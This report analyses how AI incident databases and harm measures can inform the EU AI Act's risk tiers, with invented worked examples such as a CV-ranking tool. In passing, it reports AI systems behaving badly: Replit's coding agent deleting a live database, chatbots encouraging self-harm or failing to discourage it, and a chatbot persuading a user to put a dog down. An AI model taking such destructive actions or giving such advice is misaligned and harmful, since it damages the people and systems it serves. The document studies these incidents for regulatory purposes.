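A regulator interested in recruitment software might first ask how often AI harms workers. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched both databases on 1 August 2024 to answer roughly that question and got very different totals.

AIM had a label for affected groups, so Ledford could filter for workers, along with the United States and dates from January 2023 onwards. The search returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. The AIID had no such filter, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and ran seven keyword searches on the news reports, including "hiring", "firing" and "worker death". The searches found more than 120 incidents, and Ledford kept 57 after reading the matching reports.

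These figures do not mean that the AIID misses nine in ten labour incidents, because the two sets differ in several ways:

- AIM marked 35% of its worker incidents as future threats, while Ledford excluded speculative harm from the AIID set. Without the future threats, the AIM figure would be about 390.
- AIM's "workers" label includes people who build AI, such as engineers under pressure to deliver. Ledford left out the internal staffing of AI companies.
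- The AIM search covered 19 months and one country. The AIID search covered the whole database.

Even within one database, the total depends heavily on the search terms. In the AIID, "scheduling" matched six incidents, all about labour, while "hiring" matched 44, only 21 of which were about labour. Counting every match for "hiring" would roughly double the apparent number of labour incidents, and searching only for "scheduling" would miss most of them.

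News coverage also distorts the distribution of incidents across sectors. AIM's worker incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage, and 70% of the worker incidents in that sector were future threats. Ledford warns that the volume of reporting can be unrelated to how exposed an industry's workers are. A labour inspectorate that allocated staff by these counts would assign too many inspectors to arts and entertainment.

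### Harms from generative AI

The same biases affect counts by type of harm. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues searched the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository by hand and found 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out AIM because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled every disagreement by discussion. They assigned up to two harms to each incident and as many failures as applied.

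Harm to autonomy was the largest category, with 178 cases. Most involved impersonation or the loss of rights over creative work or a person's likeness. Political and economic harm came second with 106 cases, nearly all of them political manipulation. Human rights and civil liberties accounted for 14, physical harm for 9 and environmental harm for 2.

Problems with how people used the system were a cause of 301 incidents (60%), and malicious use was a cause of 198 (40%). Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. Li and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, which found that the user was usually the one harmed.

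These numbers don't reliably rank risks because they depend on what the press reports. Li and colleagues expect the press to overreport deepfakes, which are sensational and easy to understand. They expect too few reports about training data and safeguards, because companies have little reason to publish the problems they find in testing. People who secretly use generative AI at work or university will also try to keep it from being reported. The study does support the narrower conclusion that malicious use is common among the generative-AI harms that reach the press, so a provider that plans only for malfunctions will overlook much of what has already gone wrong.

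When reports did not establish whether anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed the worst. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as if the advice had been wrong and the user had suffered serious harm. This is a reasonable way to find out what could go wrong, but the totals mix harm that happened with harm that might have happened. A minimum count of actual harm would require separating the two.

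### Looking for harm on social media

Some harms appear in online complaints long before a newspaper covers them, if one ever does. *Move Fast and Mend Things*, published in October 2026, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model kept about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI.

The main advantage of tracking posts is speed. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model some users had become attached to. Posts about grief for a lost AI companion rose within days, and rose again in February 2026, when the company retired GPT-4o permanently. A database built on news of accidents and lawsuits would probably have recorded little of this.

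The 575,000 posts are much less useful as a count of harm. About 45% fall at least partly under user frustration, and many of those are routine complaints about a product. The researchers also checked 50 of the posts the model had kept and found that 15 were not about AI harm, which suggests that the same is true of around 170,000 of the 575,000.

The number of relevant posts that the filter missed is harder to estimate. Its reported recall, the share of relevant posts it caught, is 97%. That figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of kept and rejected posts, but in the full collection the filter rejected about nine times as many as it kept. One of the 50 rejected posts in the sample was relevant. If that rate held across the full collection, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and its recall was closer to 80%, though a single post is a weak basis for any estimate.

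Reddit's users are also younger, more often male, more American and more educated than the general public. Over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing. Complaints about automated hiring are common enough to have their own category, but an applicant whom the hypothetical ranking tool placed near the bottom could only post a suspicion that it treats older applicants differently. Such posts could give a regulator a reason to investigate, but they could not show that the suspicion is correct.

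### Rating severity from 1 to 5

Early severity ratings gave each incident a single score. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes a CSET taxonomy in which two annotators independently classified each incident. They rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and marked 16 unclear.

In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model gives each incident a separate score for every category of harm, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. A facial recognition error that led to a wrongful arrest might score 1 for property damage and 4 for civil rights. The tracker has added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse to its ten original categories.

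The scores rank harms by severity but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so an average of several scores has no clear meaning. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. A score of 1 can mean either trivial harm or no reported harm of that type. If a newspaper doesn't mention that a victim lost money, the incident scores 1 for financial loss, just as it would if the loss had been a few euros.

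Scores in different categories are not comparable either, because the levels are not equivalent across categories, according to Mylius. Yet MIT describes one of the tracker's ready-made charts as sorting incidents by their highest score in any category, which puts a 4 for financial loss beside a 4 for physical harm. This makes serious cases easy to find, but the scale does not support treating the two scores as equally severe.

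The ratings are probably more dependable for tangible harms, for which CSET considers the data more consistent and less noisy. Mylius likewise found that the language model and human raters disagreed more often on qualitative categories than on quantitative ones. Severity scores are therefore likely to be less reliable for recruitment and similar Annex III uses. Language models can also bias the scores by clustering them in a narrow part of the scale, as MIT notes in its validation report.

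### AI Harmonics

Because severity scores only rank harms, some researchers have looked for an index that needs no more than a ranking. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes one based on which groups of people each type of harm affects.

The user of the index first ranks the affected groups from least to most serious. With *M* groups, the ranks run from 1 to *M*. For each category of harm, *f*ⱼ is the share of coded cases that affected the group with rank *j*. The index, AIH, is the area under a curve through the points

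(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₖ, *k*/*M*), for *k* = 0, 1, …, *M*

where the first coordinate is zero when *k* = 0. Joining the points with straight lines and working out the area gives a simpler formula:

AIH = (average rank of the affected groups − ½) / *M*

Suppose there are nine groups, and half the cases in a category affected the group ranked 5 and the other half affected the group ranked 9. The average rank is 7, so AIH is 6.5 / 9, or about 0.72. A higher score means the harm falls more heavily on groups near the top of the ranking.

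Vei and colleagues tested the index on 816 annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. They ranked artists and content creators lowest, workers fifth, users sixth, vulnerable groups seventh, government eighth and the general public highest. They call this order illustrative and say that anyone applying the index can choose their own. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest scores that any order could produce.

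| Type of harm | AIH | Average rank, out of 9 | Range under any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 8.2 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 7.1 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 7.1 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 6.5 | 0.21 to 0.78 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 5.3 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 5.1 | 0.35 to 0.67 |

Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need urgent attention. This conclusion depends on how they ordered the affected groups, which gives political and economic harm almost the highest possible score. The ranking of harms barely changed when they randomly swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, but such swaps test only small disagreements about the order. Someone who thought harm to workers or vulnerable groups mattered more than harm to the general public could reach a quite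 different result.

The index's severity measure is also unusual because it depends on how the harmed person is classified rather than how badly they were hurt. A worker's death and a worker's bruise both count as physical harm to a worker, so both contribute a rank of 5. Older applicants harmed by the ranking tool might count as "subjects", ranked second, or as a vulnerable group, ranked seventh, for the same harm.

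AIH also does not measure frequency, because it uses only shares within each category. A category with three cases can score the same as one with three hundred. The 816 annotations cover fewer than 816 incidents, since several people could annotate the same one. They date from March and April 2024, when Abercrombie and colleagues were testing the AIAAIC-based taxonomy on 39 incidents, so they may describe only a few dozen events. AIH could help a regulator make its priorities explicit, but it does not measure risk as the AI Act defines it.

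### From a count to a rate

To compare how often two kinds of system cause harm, an analyst has to correct the number of records for reporting and for use:

**rate = recorded incidents / (probability of being recorded × amount of use)**

Multiplying a system's rate of harm by its amount of use gives the expected number of harmful events. Multiplying that number by the chance that such an event enters the database gives the expected number of records. The formula reverses this calculation to estimate the rate of harm from the number of records.

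In an invented example, type A is a widely used product whose failures usually make the news. Type B is used less often, and its failures are easy to miss.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 12 | 3 |
| Probability of being recorded | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Uses | 10 million | 1 million |
| Records per million uses | 1.2 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful events | 20 | 60 |
| Estimated events per million uses | 2 | 60 |

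Type A has four times as many records, but type B causes harm 30 times as often per use. Correcting for use alone reverses the ranking, and correcting for reporting as well makes the gap much wider. The formula does not include severity, so a regulator should still worry more about type A if its events were deaths and type B's were delayed refunds.

Analysts rarely know the probability that a database records a given harm. To estimate it, they would have to find harms another way, such as by surveying victims, and check how many the database contains. Consumer fraud is one of the few areas with a comparable figure. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud in the United States complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, which would put the number of victims at about 20 times the number of complaints. The surveys behind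 the 4.8% figure date from 2005 to 2017, well before deepfake scams became common.

Outsiders usually don't know the amount of use either, although the provider may. The rate also depends on what counts as a "use", which for a ranking tool could be an application, a vacancy or an employer. Suppose the invented tool's single record concerns one employer that handled 5,000 of the 200,000 applications. The rate is then one recorded case per 40 employers, or one per 200,000 applications, or, if the fault affected every applicant at that employer, one affected application in 40. These rates measure different things, and a report that gave only one could make the tool look very safe or very dangerous.

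### Using ranges and bounds

When inputs are uncertain, a range reflects what is known better than a single number. Suppose the analyst believes only that the database records between 30% and 90% of type A's events, and between 1% and 30% of type B's. Type A's rate then lies between 1.3 and 4 per million uses, and type B's between 10 and 300. Type B's estimate is very imprecise, but even its lowest value is well above type A's highest. If type B might have been used as many as 10 million times, however, its rate could be as low as 1 per million, and the analyst could no longer conclude that it is higher than type A's.

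Chance also matters when there are few records. If the events are independent, three records are compatible at the usual 95% level with a long-run average between about 0.6 and 8.8. With the original inputs, type B's rate could therefore be between 12 and 175 per million. This calculation would not be valid if all three records came from the same faulty software update.

If the records are accurate and do not overlap, the true rate of harm is at least the number of records divided by the amount of use, because there cannot be more records than events. Type B therefore harms someone at least 3 times per million uses. If that were already unacceptable, the authority could act without knowing how many events went unrecorded.

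### What trends can show

Changes in an incident rate over time can be easier to estimate than its level. If a database records the same proportion of incidents in both years, that unknown proportion cancels out when an analyst divides one year's recorded rate by the other's. If type B's records rose from three to six while its use doubled, the recorded rate would be unchanged. But if press interest had raised the proportion of incidents recorded from 5% to 10%, the true rate would have halved.

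Mengesha and colleagues built their framework around such comparisons. The analyst first writes a precise question: how many harmful events happen in a given period among a certain group exposed to a certain system? The analyst then estimates harm and exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm, for two periods. Direct measurements are best, but without them the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts. If the plausible range still spans more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate.

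The trends in use and in harm per use together determine one of four labels. "Escalating" means that harm per use is rising while use is stable or growing. "Mitigating" means that use is growing but harm per use is not rising. "Concentrating" means that use is shrinking but harm per use is not falling. "Receding" means that harm per use is falling while use is stable or shrinking. Anything too uncertain to label is "unclassifiable".

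Self-driving vehicles are the strongest example because US companies have to report certain crashes. Reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, so the label is "mitigating" even though the number of reported incidents nearly doubled.

The same label is much less convincing for chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had 4 million conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. On these estimates, the share of conversations with bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%.

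That fall comes almost entirely from figures that OpenAI published about its own models. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the estimated number of conversations by OpenAI's share of undesired responses, then divided by that same number, so the estimates of use largely cancel out. OpenAI measured its models on particularly challenging conversations, which may not be typical. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. Mengesha and colleagues give the "mitigating" label a probability of about 59%, but this does not fully reflect how much the result depends on one company's test.

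Three other questions could not be classified. One was about wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, had documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, but nobody knew how many searches local police ran. The other two were about cyberattacks on large financial companies and deepfake investment scams. Exposure is especially hard to measure for deliberate misuse because attackers do not report failed attempts.

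Shares of incidents are a poor substitute for rates. In MIT's tracker, the proportion of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion linked to fraud and manipulation rose. AI systems may have become more reliable, but the first proportion would also fall if system failures stayed as common and reports of fraud increased.

### Rare and unprecedented harm

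A database with no record of a catastrophe is weak evidence that none will happen. If a system has had *n* independent uses without a recorded event, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3 / (*p* × *n*), where *p* is the probability that an event is recorded. For type A, with 10 million uses and a *p* of 0.6, the limit is one event per 2 million uses. If use then grew to 100 million a year, as many as 50 events a year would be consistent with the clean record. A catastrophe would be hard to miss, so *p* could be higher, but even with *p* equal to 1 the limit would be 30 events a year.

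This calculation also assumes that future uses resemble past ones. A new model may do things no earlier model could, and an agent with access to a payment system can cause losses that a chatbot without that access cannot. Past incidents contain little information about either. Li and colleagues limit their study to "existing risk", which they define as risk whose instances have already caused harm in the real world. They accept that long-term planning also requires some work on existential risks, which their method cannot find.

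Rare events can dominate the total damage. If 999 incidents cost €10,000 each and one costs €1 billion, the average is about €1 million. An analyst using only records from before the largest incident would have estimated €10,000, which is too low by a factor of about 100.

Near misses and laboratory demonstrations fill part of the gap because they show dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone, which is one reason to record AI hazards alongside incidents in a database. But this evidence mainly shows that harm could occur in a particular way. Estimating how likely that harm is, and how severe it would be, still requires testing, engineering analysis and expert judgement.

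### Slow and diffuse harm

Other harms are common but never produce an event that a journalist could report. Li and colleagues point out that both of their source databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that accumulate over months or years, such as the devaluation of human creativity, are unlikely to appear. MIT says that its severity scale does not capture harms such as labour displacement, which build up across many events. A similar problem may explain why one version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* had only one incident rated above negligible for direct environmental damage.

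Discrimination can be diffuse in the same way. Suppose 50,000 of the ranking tool's 200,000 applications each year come from people over 50, and the tool lowers their chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. They lose 500 interviews a year. No rejected applicant can tell whether they lost an interview because of the tool, since nine in ten would have been rejected anyway, but someone with access to all the rankings could quickly find the gap.

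For harm of this kind, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. They recommend the same sources for harms too private for people to report and for harms so widespread that a population survey would easily detect them. Mandatory reporting of serious incidents may help with some of these gaps, though providers can report only what they have noticed.

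### Why the counts are still useful

Defenders of incident databases can accept these criticisms and still use counts as lower bounds. Mengesha and colleagues argue that underreporting is so extensive that even a database with some duplicates gives a reasonable minimum for most types of harm. This is probably right for harms such as fraud, where victims vastly outnumber complaints. The assumption is riskier for deaths and other heavily covered events, because one case can generate many entries. The AIID also contains unproven allegations. An analyst should therefore remove duplicates, general stories and disputed claims before treating a count as a minimum.

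A single well-documented incident can also prove that a harm is possible, even if a provider says it cannot happen. It can reveal a sequence of mistakes that nobody had thought to test, as with the school weapons detector. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* argues that prevention requires knowing how AI leads to harm in practice as well as in theory, and uses incident data to study this.

A confirmed record can justify a closer look at a type of system, and a high minimum rate can justify intervention. Before treating a low count as a sign of safety, however, a regulator would need evidence that people had used the system widely and that someone would have noticed if it had caused harm.

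## Assigning a system to a risk tier

A provider cannot determine its product's risk tier just from evidence that this kind of software causes harm, even if the evidence is solid. It must classify the system before selling it, when there may be no incidents to consult, and most of the legal questions it must answer are about what the system is for. Incident records can change the answers to some of these questions but not others.

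### The questions in order

Under the AI Act, a provider can work through six questions:

1. Is it an AI system as the Act defines the term? If not, the Act does not apply.
2. Does it involve a prohibited practice? If so, the ban applies and the remaining questions fall away.
3. Is it a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and does that product need a third-party assessment before sale? If so, it is high-risk.
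4. If not, does its intended purpose match a use listed in Annex III? If it matches none, the system is not high-risk.
5. Does one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) apply to the listed use? If not, the system is high-risk.
6. Does the system profile people? If so, it cannot benefit from an exception and is high-risk.

Transparency duties need a separate check.

The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. The Commission took comments until 23 July and appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. The Commission plans to adopt one by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's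 Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The first question is whether the software is an AI system, which means that it infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Software that only follows hand-written rules does not do this, so a ranking tool that deducted points for each year since graduation would probably not qualify. It could treat older applicants as badly as a trained model does, but evidence of that harm would not bring it under the AI Act.

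Systems that fall just outside a ban usually end up in the high-risk tier. For example, the European Commission treats emotion recognition as high-risk where the ban does not apply.

Incident reports could strongly affect whether a system falls under the two bans added in 2026, on fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Under the recitals to the European Union's amendments, the bans cover products intended to generate such material, as well as general tools without adequate safeguards for which it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Repeated reports of people using an image generator to undress photographs of their classmates would be good evidence that the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. Under the recitals, safeguards should also correct misuse that people have observed or reported. A provider that ignored such reports could therefore find that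 a product it had considered legal was prohibited.

### Products and safety components

Under the amended definition in Osborne Clarke's mark-up of the Act, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them, whatever the provider meant it to do.

The European Commission illustrates the difference with household gas appliances. Software that adjusts combustion to save fuel has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire, an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating around a household's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would at worst cause discomfort or a higher bill.

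The draft guidelines quote the definition from before the July amendments, but the example should still hold, because the new exclusion for optimisation software does not extend to dangerous failures. The clause on dangerous failures mentions only health and safety, while the definition also covers property, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies to an optimiser whose failure might flood an empty building.

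The amendments also narrowed the condition on third-party assessment. An assessment no longer counts if the product needs it only because of risks such as radio interference.

Incident evidence bears directly on this part of the test because the failure criterion depends on how a component behaves. The Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of dangerous failure. A confirmed case in which a controller fault caused a carbon monoxide leak would be strong evidence that the criterion is met, at least for appliances of the same design. A lack of recorded incidents would help the provider much less, especially if the product were new.

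### Intended purpose and general tools

Annex III covers eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, but only specific uses within each. The list is exhaustive, so a use that is not on it stays outside the high-risk tier, however harmful it is, until the Commission adds it.

A provider cannot avoid a listed use by adding a human reviewer. According to the European Commission, human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is a minor one that qualifies for an exception. Splitting the software into modules doesn't help either if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that work together. Consistent with this, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) ties an agent's classification to the domain in which it works, not to its architecture.

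Products with many purposes are harder to classify. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk because people can use them for anything. The European Commission's draft answer depends on how the provider presents the tool. If the provider describes it as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows one, such as recruiters using the tool to sort CVs.

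This is a broad reading of the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. Where a provider's description is vague, the Commission is filling the gaps with foreseeable uses. It has good reason to, since providers would otherwise benefit from saying as little as possible, but a provider might well challenge this reading in court.

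Incident reports can help fill the same gaps. Suppose newspapers report that managers are pasting CVs into a general chatbot and asking it to rank the applicants. A provider that had never excluded this use would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. If the provider had clearly excluded it in all its materials, the same reports would be evidence of misuse, and the chatbot would stay outside the high-risk tier. The employer might then have changed the system's purpose, and if so, the Act would give the employer the provider's duties.

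### The exceptions

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk tier if the provider intends it only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of an activity that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
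- prepare for an assessment

The European Commission interprets all four narrowly. Its recruitment examples show where it would draw the line.

| What the software does | Outcome in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Checks professional accreditation in an official register | Exempt | Only confirms a fact |
| Organises CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | No material effect on selection |
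| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and skills | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Writes a job description, then judges CVs against it | High-risk | Evaluates applicants |
| Checks anonymised past hiring decisions for bias | Exempt | Covers only completed decisions |
| Looks for unusual hiring decisions by evaluating recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk | Profiles recruiters |
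| Suggests changes to a CV, for the applicant's eyes only | Outside Annex III | Not part of the employer's selection |

Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but it can be if the system uses the result to draw conclusions about them.

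Sources disagree on whether the exceptions require a separate estimate of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes classification at this stage as requiring an assessment of the concrete probability of significant harm to individuals. The European Commission rejects any such separate assessment. In its view, a system that meets one of the four conditions may be deemed not to pose a significant risk, even if some risk remains. The wording of Article 6(3) favours the Commission's view because, although it begins with the absence of significant risk, it then makes any one of the four conditions sufficient.

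If providers had to estimate the probability of harm, incident rates would be relevant evidence, despite the problems with calculating them. But on the Commission's reading, only the system's task and its influence on decisions matter. A hundred complaints about double-booked interviews would show that a scheduling tool was bad at scheduling, but they would not make it high-risk. However, complaints that it kept giving disabled applicants the last slots, after employers had filled the posts, would suggest that it was influencing who got the job.

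### Classifying the ranking tool

The invented ranking tool is easy to classify. It is an AI system, assuming it uses a trained model. Ranking job applicants is not a prohibited practice. Annex I does not cover recruitment software, but Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's first example of a high-risk recruitment system is a tool that scores and ranks applicants for recruiters, who can override it.

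No exception applies because the ranking evaluates applicants and influences who gets an interview. The tool also profiles people, since it uses their personal data to predict how well they would do a job. This profiling would make it high-risk even if it met one of the four conditions.

The newspaper's report about older applicants does not affect the tool's classification. The tool would be high-risk even if it had never treated anyone unfairly, and proof of widespread discrimination would not move it into a higher tier.

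### When an authority disagrees

Incident evidence matters more when a provider has claimed an exception. The provider must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the system's intended purpose, identify the listed use it matches and the exception that applies, and show why the system does not profile anyone. A market surveillance authority can ask to see the document at any time.

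According to Osborne Clarke, Article 80 of the Act requires an authority to evaluate an exempted system if it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk. The authority must evaluate the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, so the guidelines have more practical weight than their non-binding status suggests. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, the provider must make it comply by a deadline or face a fine. A provider that misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules faces a fine even if it meets the deadline.

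Suppose the company had sold the ranking tool as a searchable CV database and claimed an exception, and a newspaper then reported that employers interview only the applicants at the top of the search results. That could give the authority sufficient reason to open an evaluation, but it would need the manual, the sales material and the software to complete one. If the software orders the results by a built-in "match score", it evaluates applicants and never qualified for the exception. If it lists applicants alphabetically and recruiters stop reading partway through, the employers have a problem, but the provider's claim may well stand.

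As worded, Article 80 covers only systems exempted under Article 6(3), not those the provider considered outside Annex III from the start. Such a provider does not have to document or register its reasoning, so the authority may not know that the product exists. The authority could still use Article 79, which applies to any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Evidence of harm is central to that procedure, and the authority may first hear of the system from a news story.

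### How consistently people and models classify systems

Researchers have rarely measured whether different people would put the same product in the same tier. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) presents a web tool that guides users through the Act's classification scheme and analyses how practitioners used it. No earlier empirical study had examined how practitioners, particularly those without legal expertise, apply the scheme. The two reviewers in the MIT test described earlier agreed only moderately on AI Act levels, but they lacked the product documentation that a provider's lawyers would have.

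*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tests language models on short scenarios that specify a system's domain, type, input data and intended use. The model must label each system prohibited, high-risk, limited or minimal. This makes it easy to compare models, but they don't have to work out the intended use themselves. That is often the hardest step with a real system, because the provider may describe its purpose in a manual, a contract and several advertisements that contradict each other.

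The benchmark's "limited" label also doesn't match the Act's transparency duties. The benchmark applies it to certain systems in or near critical domains, but the duties depend on features such as talking to people or generating synthetic media. A chatbot that recommends films can have transparency duties even though it isn't in or near a critical domain.

"Limited risk" is not a legal category in the Act. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested AI assistants on questions about the Act, including one that asked for all its risk categories. One marking criterion required any answer that used "limited risk" to explain that the phrase has no legal definition, and 33 out of 48 answers failed it. On a criterion about systems already on the market, 36 out of 48 failed. One of those answers mentioned systems for public authorities but left out the EU's own large-scale IT systems.

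These tests mostly measured whether legal answers were complete and precise, so they do not show how often an assistant would put a product in the wrong tier. But they suggest that a company should check an assistant's terms against the Act. Specialists also disagree on the number of tiers, since *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* counts three and the benchmark has four.

### Vocabularies that link harm to legal terms

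Companies could prevent some disagreements by describing their systems in the same terms. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two vocabularies for this purpose, in a format that software can search. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) defines 56 general concepts and the relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 terms that are more specific, including 118 for purposes and 44 for sources of risk.

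One half of AIRO describes how a system is used, and the other describes what could go wrong. A relation called "hasRisk" joins them. The ranking tool's entry might look like this:

| AIRO concept | Entry for the ranking tool | Possible legal use |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Employment | Finding the relevant area of Annex III |
| Purpose | Ranking job applicants | Matching a listed use |
| AI subject | Job applicants | Identifying whose rights are at stake |
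| Risk source | Unrepresentative training data | Risk management |
| Consequence | Lower rankings for older applicants | Risk management |
| Impact | Lost interviews, possible discrimination | Assessing harm to fundamental rights |
| Risk control | Comparing rankings across age groups | Documenting what the provider did about it |

The first three rows contain most of the information used in the Annex III test, and an incident record would mainly fill the rows on consequence and impact. An authority could therefore search for every recorded harm linked to a listed purpose, if the databases used the same terms. It could also see that the tool's high-risk classification does not depend on the harm entries.

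The split into two vocabularies makes them easier to update. Golpayegani and colleagues reviewed seven versions of the AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the final text, and found that the general concepts hardly changed while the lists under them did. VAIR still includes some purposes that legislators dropped from Annex III, so a purpose's presence in VAIR does not prove that it is high-risk.

Golpayegani and colleagues tested the vocabularies on an invented exam-monitoring tool and two incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. They deliberately chose cases that already looked high-risk, so the exercise shows that the terms can be used to describe such systems, but it doesn't show that they can be used to distinguish high-risk systems from others.

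One of the incidents also shows how much classification still depends on interpretation. Uber used facial recognition to verify its drivers' identity, which Golpayegani and colleagues treat as an employment use. Annex III's entry on remote biometric identification excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. On the employment entry, however, the European Commission says that permanently suspending someone's account on a work platform can amount to dismissal, and long or frequent suspensions may have similar effects. The right tier may therefore depend on what happens to a driver after a failed match. Drivers' complaints could reveal this when the provider's documents only mention "verification".

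### Recorded incidents by tier

The MIT AI Risk Repository's current tracker page lists 5% of AIID incidents in the prohibited tier and 26% in the high-risk tier, based on the language-model coding described earlier. These classifications are hypothetical because the AIID covers events worldwide, many from before the Act existed.

These shares are also unstable. An older page, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview*, gave 3% and 35%. Other figures on that page imply a total of about 1,200 incidents, roughly 425 of them high-risk. New incidents alone could have lowered the high-risk share to 26% only if the database had gained around 400 incidents, none of them high-risk. Changes to the model or its instructions therefore probably account for part of the fall.

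On current figures, about seven in ten recorded incidents fall outside the two top tiers. These shares alone cannot show whether legislators chose the wrong uses, because they ignore how much people use each kind of system. If high-risk uses made up 5% of all AI use, prohibited uses made up almost none, and the database recorded harm equally well in every tier, high-risk systems would cause about seven times as many incidents per use as systems in the lower tiers. If high-risk uses made up 40% instead, they would cause only slightly more than half as many per use. Nobody knows the true proportion, and the database does not record harm equally well in every tier.

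A large number of incidents is a reason to act, but whether high-risk duties are the right response also depends on the type of harm and whether those duties would prevent it. The most common purpose in the tracker is generating deepfake videos, and about half of all incidents were intentional. Many of these cases involve people who would ignore any instructions for use. Classifying deepfake generators as high-risk would require more paperwork and testing from their providers, which might prevent some fraud, but bans, criminal law and the duty to mark synthetic media address the problem more directly.

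If the high-risk rules work once they apply, incidents involving high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring should become rarer. A larger share of recorded harm would then come from systems outside the high-risk tier, which would also make the tiers look worse on this measure.

### Use or capability

Another way to regulate AI is by what a model can do, whatever its purpose. In its analysis of AIID incidents, CSET criticises policies that use broad capabilities, often approximated by computing power, to predict harm. It finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capability, and many of the incidents involved single-purpose systems. CSET also identifies six mechanisms by which AI deployment leads to harm, and warns that measures aimed only at models could neglect two in particular, failures of human oversight and "integration harms".

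The Dutch benefits scandal is a good argument for basing tiers on use. The model harmed people because a tax authority relied on it, and a threshold for computing power would not have caught it. A tool that ranks job applicants could likewise deprive people of interviews even if its model were small enough to run on a laptop.

CSET's finding is much weaker evidence against the AI Act's separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, because those rules are partly meant to prevent large-scale harm that is too rare or too new to appear in incident records. The correlation could also be misleading if simple systems have many incidents mainly because they have been used longer and in more places.

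More capable systems can also cause harm that the listed uses do not cover. Replit's coding agent could delete a live database only because it could operate one. A general coding assistant matches none of the uses in Annex III, so the test would normally leave it outside the high-risk tier, however much damage it could do.

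## Revising the tiers when harm is documented

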